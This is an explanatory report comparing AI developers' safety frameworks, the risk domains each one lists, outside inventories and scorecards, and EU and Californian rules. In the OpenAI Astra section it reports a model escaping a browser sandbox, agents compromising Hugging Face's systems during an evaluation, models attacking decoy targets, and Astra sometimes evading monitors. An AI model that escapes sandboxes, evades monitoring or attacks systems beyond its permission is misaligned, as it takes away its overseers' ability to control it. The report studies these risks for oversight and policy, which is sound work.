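# How outside reviewers have judged the risks covered by AI developers' safety frameworks

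## Safety frameworks and the outsiders who review them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer describes how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks in its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to have one, and the European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to give one to regulators.

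OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses "catastrophic" risk and gives examples such as threats to human existence.

Developers sort such harms into risk domains. Two familiar ones are cyberattacks and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Other domains concern the models more than the people using them. Automated AI research means AI systems speeding up AI development by doing the work of AI researchers. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend, and loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A few developers also list harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging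 ways at scale. A framework's coverage is the set of domains that it lists and that its developer commits to assess. A recognised domain missing from the framework is an exclusion, whether or not the developer gives a reason.

Much of the outside argument about safety frameworks is about the risks they leave out. Tracing a risk that one developer included helps show why omissions matter.

### How a listed risk leads to a safeguard

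OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks is a good case, because in 2026 one of its models went through the whole sequence.

The sequence starts with a threat model, which describes a path from something a model can do to a specific harm. OpenAI reasons that certain bottlenecks now limit malicious hacking. A model that removed them would let attackers automate and greatly expand what they already do, which could upset the balance between attack and defence. The threat model also says that, even without misuse, a model able to work alone for long stretches and get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring could leave the company unable to keep track of its other risks.

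OpenAI derives capability thresholds from the threat model. These are the levels of ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. The two thresholds for cyberattacks are High and Critical. A model counts as High if it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity across many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

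At the High threshold, OpenAI must tighten its security, add protections against misuse before it releases the model, and add protections against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, but continued testing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination (the chance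 that a model has already seen the test material in training), so it built a new version from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

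The safeguards had to cover both parts of the threat model, misuse and attacks by the model on its own. Against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more robustly. On a set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, it refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI's agents had recently compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while running a cyber evaluation, so OpenAI planted decoy targets around the hardest tasks from that evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with monitoring that can stop the model partway through a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reports that Astra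 sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers pushed it to.

Listing the risk in the framework led to tests, a formal designation, some delay and considerable extra protection. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests or chose who ran them, and decided that the safeguards were enough, all within four weeks of the first warning. It described partial pauses, with smaller-scale work continuing under stricter controls. An outsider cannot easily tell whether that satisfies a rule to "halt further development", because the answer depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards.

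### Why the choice of domains matters

None of this would have followed from the framework if it had not listed cybersecurity. For each deployment the framework covers, OpenAI commits to measuring only three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (its name for automated AI research). If a developer does not list a risk, its framework sets no threshold for that risk, so no test can show that the threshold has been crossed and no safeguard is required.

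A framework can also cover a risk partially. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier called "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. It sets no High or Critical level for these weapons, and it envisions responding to the risk by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

The same ability can therefore have different consequences at different companies. Anthropic's current policy has a table of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, so an Anthropic model that could do everything Astra can do would not cross a cyber threshold.

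Anthropic does not ignore hacking. The company describes the policy as one part of its approach to safety, deliberately limited to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and points to its usage policy and other research for other risks. Any developer can test for a danger that its framework omits, but it does so at its own discretion, and outsiders have no published threshold to hold it to.

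Some frameworks name risks without setting a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The three without them are from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA.

### From one framework to twelve

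METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind's first version came out on 17 May 2024, according to the version list on *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to evaluate their models for severe risks and to publish a framework for managing those risks. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, had only three frameworks to compare, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The nine companies not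 in METR's comparison were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

That left eight signatories without a framework of the kind they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, named six that had published nothing by late 2025:

- 01.AI
- Inflection AI
- Minimax
- Mistral AI
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu AI

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Reviews of frameworks almost inevitably leave out developers that have not published one, so any average across published frameworks describes only the developers that have.

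Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The table gives the newest version known as of December 2026 for four leading developers, next to the version METR examined for its survey a year earlier.

| Developer | Framework | Newest version | Date | Version in METR's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 2.2 |
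| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 3.0 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | 8 April 2026 | Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Framework |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 2 |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. METR's *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4 as Anthropic's latest in mid-November 2026, while Google DeepMind's own list confirms version 3.1 only up to July. Meta announced its replacement framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, committed the company to revising the Preparedness Framework. Its safety announcements for October and early November included no new version.

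Three of the four documents have changed since METR surveyed them, so anyone reading a criticism of "Anthropic's framework" or "Meta's framework" has to check which version the critic reviewed.

OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026. It introduced the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as an account of how its practices fit the new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework, so whether a reviewer counts manipulation as covered depends on which document they read.

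### Inventories, scorecards and commentary

Outside reviews of these documents come in three kinds, which answer different questions.

Inventories record what the frameworks contain without rating them. METR's survey, the fullest, lists the threat models that each framework covers and quotes the relevant passages, so readers can check each entry against the developer's own words. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also produced inventories. In a list, however, a risk domain with worked-out thresholds can look much the same as one mentioned only in passing. METR warns that indexing a document does not mean endorsing it. METR is not a detached observer, because it proposed frameworks in the first place and offers help to companies that write them.

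Scorecards grade developers against fixed criteria. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has produced the most detailed one for frameworks. For Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks, which made 780 separate judgements, each with a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria fall under four headings:

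- Risk identification includes the search for risks nobody has listed yet, and risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a risk could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation asks how much risk the developer will accept and how it would measure it.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards.
- Risk governance concerns who makes the decisions and who checks them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which experts grade companies on their safety practices as a whole. AI Lab Watch, a website, also scores companies on more than their frameworks. These scores depend on the standard used, and reviewers have chosen quite different standards. SaferAI borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking, arguing that the public may expect the same level of assurance from AI companies. Readers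 who think those industries are a poor model for such a new technology will interpret a low score from SaferAI differently.

Academic researchers have worked partly on the standards for judging frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite Alaga and colleagues (2024), who proposed a rubric with seven criteria graded from A to F but did not apply it. Stelling and colleagues also cite studies of vague thresholds, weak governance and doubtful measurement.

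Critical commentary has no fixed criteria. Usually one person reads one framework closely and argues with it, often within days of publication. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi discussed OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. He asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, about the company's reasoning and got the answer that it was "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". A chatbot's answer doesn't settle the matter, but the underlying objection, that an earlier version of the framework had treated extreme persuasion as a critical danger, is serious. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post about that version of the framework, welcomed a higher security standard and found the new section on governance thin.

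Commentary is the least systematic of the three and can't be averaged, but it can show how the parts of a framework fit together, which a list of domains cannot. For example, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 revision for its clearer structure and for addressing misalignment inside the company, then pointed out how much depends on the cyber thresholds. At the High level, cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three Tracked Categories that calls for protections against a misaligned model. If OpenAI had set the High cyber threshold too high, a model could reach High in biology or AI research without the framework's table requiring any such protections.

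## The lists of risks that frameworks are measured against

A reviewer who calls a risk "missing" from a framework is comparing the framework with a list of risks it should cover, but there is no agreed list. SaferAI wrote its own for its scorecard, the European Union and California have each put one into their rules, and academic researchers have compiled far longer ones. The same framework can have one clear gap when measured against one list and about twenty against another.

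### SaferAI's four domains and the research behind them

Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's scorecard, expect the framework of a chatbot developer to cover cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. They treat automated AI research as a loss-of-control risk and want developers to divide loss of control further, for example into deception by a model or a model copying itself to other machines.

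A developer can omit one of these domains and still meet the standard for coverage if it justifies the omission well. SaferAI accepts support from the scientific literature, from named outside experts, or from the developer's own threat modelling if the developer is open about that modelling.

SaferAI's general method comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues. For the choice of domains, Stelling and colleagues cite three academic works on AI risk as examples. These works cover many more than four risks, so SaferAI's list is a selection. It also closely resembles what developers were already doing, since nine of the twelve frameworks monitored two to four domains, typically from this same set. Passing the test therefore shows that a framework matches its more thorough competitors, but doesn't show that it covers the risks that matter most.

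One of the three works, the AI Risk Repository, shows how much the selection leaves out. A team led from MIT searched academic databases, followed citations in both directions and consulted experts to find existing classifications of AI risk. The first version, from 2024, drew 777 risks from 43 classifications and sorted them into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
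- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction, such as overreliance on AI
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems

The repository's risk domains divide into 23 subdomains. A second scheme sorts the same risks by cause, according to whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. The repository includes risks because somebody has already classified them, regardless of their likelihood or severity. It is therefore useful for finding risks that a short list omits, but a poor standard for judging whether a policy about catastrophes covers enough.

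### The risks named in European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

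A developer could argue for a long time about what that includes. The EU's code of practice narrows the argument by naming four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of that part of the code, describes them as follows:

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials, for instance by making them easier for malicious people to obtain.
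- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and AI systems improving other AI systems on their own.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

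For each of these four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It can base tiers on other criteria only for other risks. The code also requires signatories to search for further systemic risks, and its examples include risks to privacy, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare.

The four named risks came out of a negotiation. A recital in the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that "international approaches" had identified by then. The code's second draft still named large-scale illegal discrimination as a fifth systemic risk, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The final version lists discrimination only among the examples for the wider search.

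California's SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk". An official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the start of the definition: a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion of damage to property also qualifies. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

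- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

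This list is narrower than the EU's. Read literally, it leaves out attacks by a hacker who uses a model as a tool and supervises it closely, although such hackers are a large part of OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks. Manipulation counts only if it amounts to a listed crime such as extortion or fraud. Automated AI research is not on the list, though a model that escaped control as a result of it would count.

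However, some developers set a higher threshold for severe harm than California law does, even where their frameworks name the right domains. An incident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

SB 53 also gives developers more room than the code. Their frameworks must describe how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law does not expressly require a threshold for each harm in the definition. The list of harms also may not keep up with the technology, because the law requires a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" but not of "catastrophic risk".

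### Which developers the lists bind in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code is voluntary, and signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes seven of the twelve developers that SaferAI scored: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA are not on the list.

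Meta publicly refused to sign the code. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Act still applies to Meta, so if one of its models poses systemic risk, the company must show in some other way that it has dealt with that risk. But it has made no promise about the four risks the code names.

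SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it if they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Stelling and colleagues note fines of up to $1 million per violation.

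Two more states have passed similar laws that are not yet in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the law's original definition of the harms it covered with California's "catastrophic risk". Illinois passed SB 315 in July with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". Most of the Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits start later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

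Neither state adds a risk to California's list. Illinois does add yearly independent audits, but the auditors will test whether developers comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Such auditors have little reason to object if a framework omits a risk domain.

### Meta's 2025 framework against each list

Meta's first framework is a useful test because it was short and specific. Version 1.1, dated 3 February 2025 in AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), had two domains, one for cybersecurity and one for chemical and biological risks. A forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, quotes the six "catastrophic outcomes" that Meta placed in scope. Three are the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities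 in popular software, and widespread economic damage through fraud and scams. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons.

The framework came out before the EU code was final and before SB 53 became law, so the table compares the lists and does not show whether Meta broke a rule.

| List | Covered | Partly covered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's four domains | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
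| EU code's four named risks | Cyber offence | CBRN weapons | Harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| SB 53's catastrophic risks | Cyberattacks | CBRN weapons; other serious crimes | Evading control |
| AI Risk Repository's 23 subdomains | None in full | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation; dangerous capabilities | About 20 others |

Meta's framework has as many gaps against SaferAI's list as against the EU code, but the gaps are different. Meta could have satisfied SaferAI's list by adding manipulation and automated AI research (along with nuclear and radiological weapons). Under the code, it would also have had to deal with models that deceive people or resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to AI research. Under California's list, manipulation is not a gap except for criminal fraud and extortion, which Meta's cyber outcomes partly cover.

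The repository's number is large mostly because of how finely it divides risks. It gives six subdomains to socioeconomic and environmental harm but only one to cyberattacks and every kind of weapon combined. Meta's omission of nuclear weapons counts as a partial gap on the three short lists but is almost invisible in the repository. Comparing gap counts between lists is therefore not very informative, and a reviewer can learn more from the gaps that appear on every list.

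Reviewers criticized Meta's 2025 framework for omitting loss of control. Every list includes some version of that risk, so the criticism doesn't depend on which standard a reviewer chooses. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in 2026, added loss of control as a third area. It still has no area for manipulation, which counts against Meta under the EU's standard but mostly not under California's.

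### Should every framework follow the same list?

A common list lets reviewers compare frameworks. SaferAI could rank twelve of them because it asked the same questions about each one. Lists can also help developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend risk taxonomies to reduce blind spots and give everyone involved a shared picture of the risks.

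Developers may write their frameworks just to match the list. A company that knows a regulator will look for four headings can supply them and give little thought to what else its models might do. METR has already published a sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) built around the code's four risks, with placeholder text for developers to replace. The sample also includes an instruction to look for additional systemic risks, but filling in four ready-made sections is much easier than answering an open question.

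Some evidence suggests that the legal lists have influenced compliance documents more than developers' main policies. OpenAI put its tiers for manipulation and loss of control only in its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues chose not to score because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive. But OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion before the code was final, and without the code it might have set no tier for manipulation anywhere, which would have left outsiders without a tier to hold it to.

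Two companies can also list the same risk and test for quite different things. In its analysis of the code's second draft, MediaLaws argued that the code left a wide margin for developers' subjective judgement, and used large-scale manipulation, a named risk, as an example. By contrast, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) offers its categories only as "an aid in searching for relevant risks" and leaves readers to choose their own taxonomy. That suits a developer thinking hard about an unusual model, but reviewers can't use it to rank developers.

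The EU code requires developers to set measurable tiers for each named risk and to keep looking for other risks, which makes token coverage fairly hard to defend. SB 53 has neither requirement, so a developer could satisfy it with much thinner coverage.

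## METR's inventory of the risks each framework names

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out the risks named in twelve frameworks and is the fullest source on what developers have written. Regulators' and researchers' lists show what a framework could cover.

### How METR compiles the inventory

METR divides a framework into nine components. One is capability thresholds, and the others concern security, safeguards, conditions for stopping release or development, testing, accountability and updates. METR explains each component in a few lines and then quotes the frameworks on it, usually with page numbers. Two summary tables show which frameworks contain each component and which threats each framework covers. In the December 2025 edition, METR added the matching passages from the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, so a reader can compare, for example,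 a company's wording on cyberattacks with the code's or the law's.

The nine headings come from the three oldest frameworks. When nine more companies published theirs, METR checked whether the new documents had the components it had already found in those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This keeps the editions comparable, but anything a new framework does differently may not fit under any heading. Cohere's framework, for instance, concentrates on risks to the businesses that use its models. METR's table lists child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination for Cohere, but none of METR's sections on particular threats covers either.

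Deciding whether a component is present also takes some judgement. Between March and December 2025, METR added Cohere to the frameworks with release safeguards and NVIDIA to those with conditions for halting development. METR's index shows no update to either framework, so METR probably changed how it read them.

Readers can check most of the entries on threats against quotations. The exceptions are the entries for Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, the three companies without capability thresholds. METR doesn't quote their frameworks in its sections on particular threats, so readers have to check those entries against the original documents.

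### The editions from 2024 to 2025

METR's first edition (2024) covered only three frameworks, and METR revised it that November. By then Magic, which develops coding models, also had a policy, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites that policy alongside the other three.

The March 2025 edition and the next one, which METR dates to 9 December 2025, each covered twelve frameworks. No later edition had appeared by November 2026.

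Three developers' entries in the threat table changed substantially between March and December 2025:

- Anthropic's gained cyber operations.
- OpenAI's lost persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and a broad category called "model autonomy". The part of that category about automated AI research survived as "AI self-improvement".
- Google DeepMind's gained harmful manipulation, and "misalignment" replaced "deceptive alignment", which means a model pretending to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own.

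Two frameworks named manipulation in March, OpenAI's and NVIDIA's. By December, OpenAI had dropped it and Google DeepMind had added it, while NVIDIA had kept it, so the total was still two. A steady total is therefore poor evidence that developers have not changed their lists.

### The risks in the December 2025 edition

The table below rearranges METR's entries by risk domain and mostly keeps the developers' own labels. A dash means METR lists nothing for that domain.

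| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN | Offensive cyber operations | Automated AI R&D | – |
| Anthropic | CBRN | Cyber operations | Autonomous AI R&D | – |
| Cohere | – | Malware | – | Child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |
| G42 | Biological | Offensive cybersecurity | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Cyber | Machine learning R&D | Harmful manipulation; misalignment |
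| Magic | Biological | Cyberoffense | AI R&D | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | – | – |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Offensive cyberoperations | Part of "advanced autonomy" | Rest of "advanced autonomy" |
| Naver | "Misuse", with biochemical weapons as the example | – | – | Loss of control |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Cyber offense | – | Persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
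| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | – |
| xAI | CBRN, under "malicious use" | Cyber weapons, under "malicious use" | – | Loss of control |

By a simple count, eleven frameworks name biological or other CBRN weapons as a risk, ten name cyberattacks, six name automated AI research, three name misalignment or loss of control, and two name manipulation. Most of these numbers would change with a stricter or looser reading of the labels.

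| Domain | Plain count | Possible range | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 11 | 6–11 | Only six frameworks name all four kinds of weapon |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | 9–12 | Anthropic's entry has no threshold; Cohere names only malware; Naver's "misuse" might include hacking |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 5–7 | Microsoft puts it under a broader heading; Meta mentions it only as a factor in other risks |
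| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 | 3–8 | Self-replication, autonomy and automated AI research may or may not count |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | 2–3 | Meta's cybersecurity domain includes automated scams that groom their victims |

The widest range is for loss of control. Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI explicitly name misalignment or loss of control. Magic's "autonomous replication and adaptation" is a plausible fourth, since it describes a model that could keep itself running on the proceeds of cybercrime and make any number of copies of itself. But Magic's threshold covers only whether the model could do this if prompted, and leaves open whether it would ever try.

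Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" is a weaker candidate because neither its High nor its Critical level refers to a model that resists control. A model reaches High if it can finish several days' worth of general office work alone, or do most coding as well as an expert. It reaches Critical if it can run the whole AI research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

The remaining three frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, address loss of control only if automated AI research counts as a loss-of-control risk, as SaferAI assumes and the EU code suggests. The share of frameworks that address loss of control in METR's table is therefore two-thirds or a quarter, depending on the definition. Critics who complain that early frameworks omitted misalignment usually have the stricter definition in mind.

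METR divides the risks more simply, into two groups. It calls biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research the "most common" threat models, and says that "some, but not all" frameworks assess autonomous replication, advanced persuasion and deceptive alignment. The first three are the most common, but automated AI research appears in exactly half of the frameworks, not in most of them. The second group leaves out unlawful discrimination, although as many frameworks name it as name manipulation.

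Autonomous replication has become less prominent as the inventory has grown. In 2024, METR's summary listed it as one of four threats that the first three frameworks covered. The December 2025 table lists it by name only for Magic.

### What an entry commits a developer to

METR's column heading is "Covered Threat Models", but most entries name only a domain, such as "CBRN". A reader can't tell from that whether the developer has worked out a path to harm, set a threshold or planned any tests.

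METR's table lists cyber operations alongside CBRN weapons and automated AI research for Anthropic, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set two thresholds for each of the other two risks and none for cyber operations. Anthropic had put cyber operations on a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation", and promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and settle on thresholds in a later version. METR explains this further down, but a reader who stopped at the table would miss it.

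OpenAI has a similar list, its Research Categories, which METR leaves out of the table. Besides nuclear and radiological weapons, the list includes autonomous replication and a model's ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards. If METR had included these categories, as it did Anthropic's, OpenAI would have had eight entries instead of three, and at least one would have counted towards misalignment. Leaving out Anthropic's list as well would have made the count for cyberattacks nine. METR quotes both lists in full, so this is more an inconsistency in the summary than a failure to report.

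Of the ten frameworks that explicitly name cyberattacks, seven describe a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's, NVIDIA's and xAI's do not. xAI relied on its ordinary refusal policy because outside tests had found its models less able at hacking than a human professional. The seven vary widely in precision. One of Magic's tests is whether a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days at least tenfold. Meta's 2025 framework referred to flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find and exploit. G42 wrote only of powerful operations that "could cause critical damage", which leaves whoever runs the test largely to decide what qualifies.

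Developers sometimes measure different things under the same label. Most thresholds for biological weapons describe what a model would enable somebody to do. xAI instead requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This tests a safeguard, and a very dangerous model would pass if it reliably refused. For loss of control, xAI requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Google DeepMind presents its newer thresholds as tentative, calling the one for manipulation "exploratory" and those for misalignment "illustrative".

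Developers also use different baselines to judge how much a model helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a fixed baseline, the tools available at some past date, from a marginal baseline, whatever is available now. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. Meta, by the Forum's account, counted only "net new" outcomes that were not already possible with existing resources, including other companies' frontier models. A new model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but stay under Meta's if a competitor had already released an equally capable one.

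The Forum recognises that the marginal approach can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little to the existing risk to cross a threshold, but the increases compound. The objection to a fixed baseline is that a developer that keeps to it may fall behind less careful competitors without making the world much safer. A reader could not tell from METR's table, or any other list of domains, which baseline a company had chosen.

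Gaps in the table are also hard to interpret. The table lists nothing on automated AI research for Meta, but METR quotes Meta's promise to account for it in evaluations as an "enabling capability" that might improve a model's other abilities. When a framework never mentions a risk, METR does not speculate about the reason.

The inventory is also a year old, and the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Meta alone would raise its plain count for misalignment or loss of control from three to five.

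### Other descriptive reviews

*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a review from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), summarises what companies, governments and researchers think an effective framework should contain. It describes emerging practices in identifying and assessing risks, in reducing them, and in governance. The review is more useful than METR's quotations to someone writing a framework, because it includes ideas that no company has adopted yet. METR's inventory is the better source for counting which companies name which risks. The review also dates from 5 February 2025, about two weeks before xAI's draft framework.

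The Frontier Model Forum describes the frameworks of its own members, so its two documents show how far those companies agree. In November 2024 it named only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as risks that frameworks should address, and reported no broad consensus on any others. By June 2025 it saw consensus emerging on a third domain, "advanced autonomous behavior", which included models that pursue unintended aims and models that rapidly improve themselves. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) covered at least two of the three domains. METR's December table is consistent with this, listing two domains for Meta and all three for the rest.

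Combining misalignment with self-improvement makes the Forum's members look more alike than they do in METR's table. Amazon and Google DeepMind both have entries under "autonomous behavior", but Amazon's covers only automated research, while Google DeepMind's also includes thresholds for a model that might undermine human control. The consensus is also among the companies whose documents the Forum is describing, so it is good evidence of what they are willing to include but much weaker evidence that they have chosen the right risks.

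Unlike METR, the Forum explains what makes a risk suitable for a framework. The model should increase the danger beyond what existing tools pose, the harm should be severe and widespread, there should be a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. The Forum suggests using these four features to decide whether a newly identified risk belongs in a framework.

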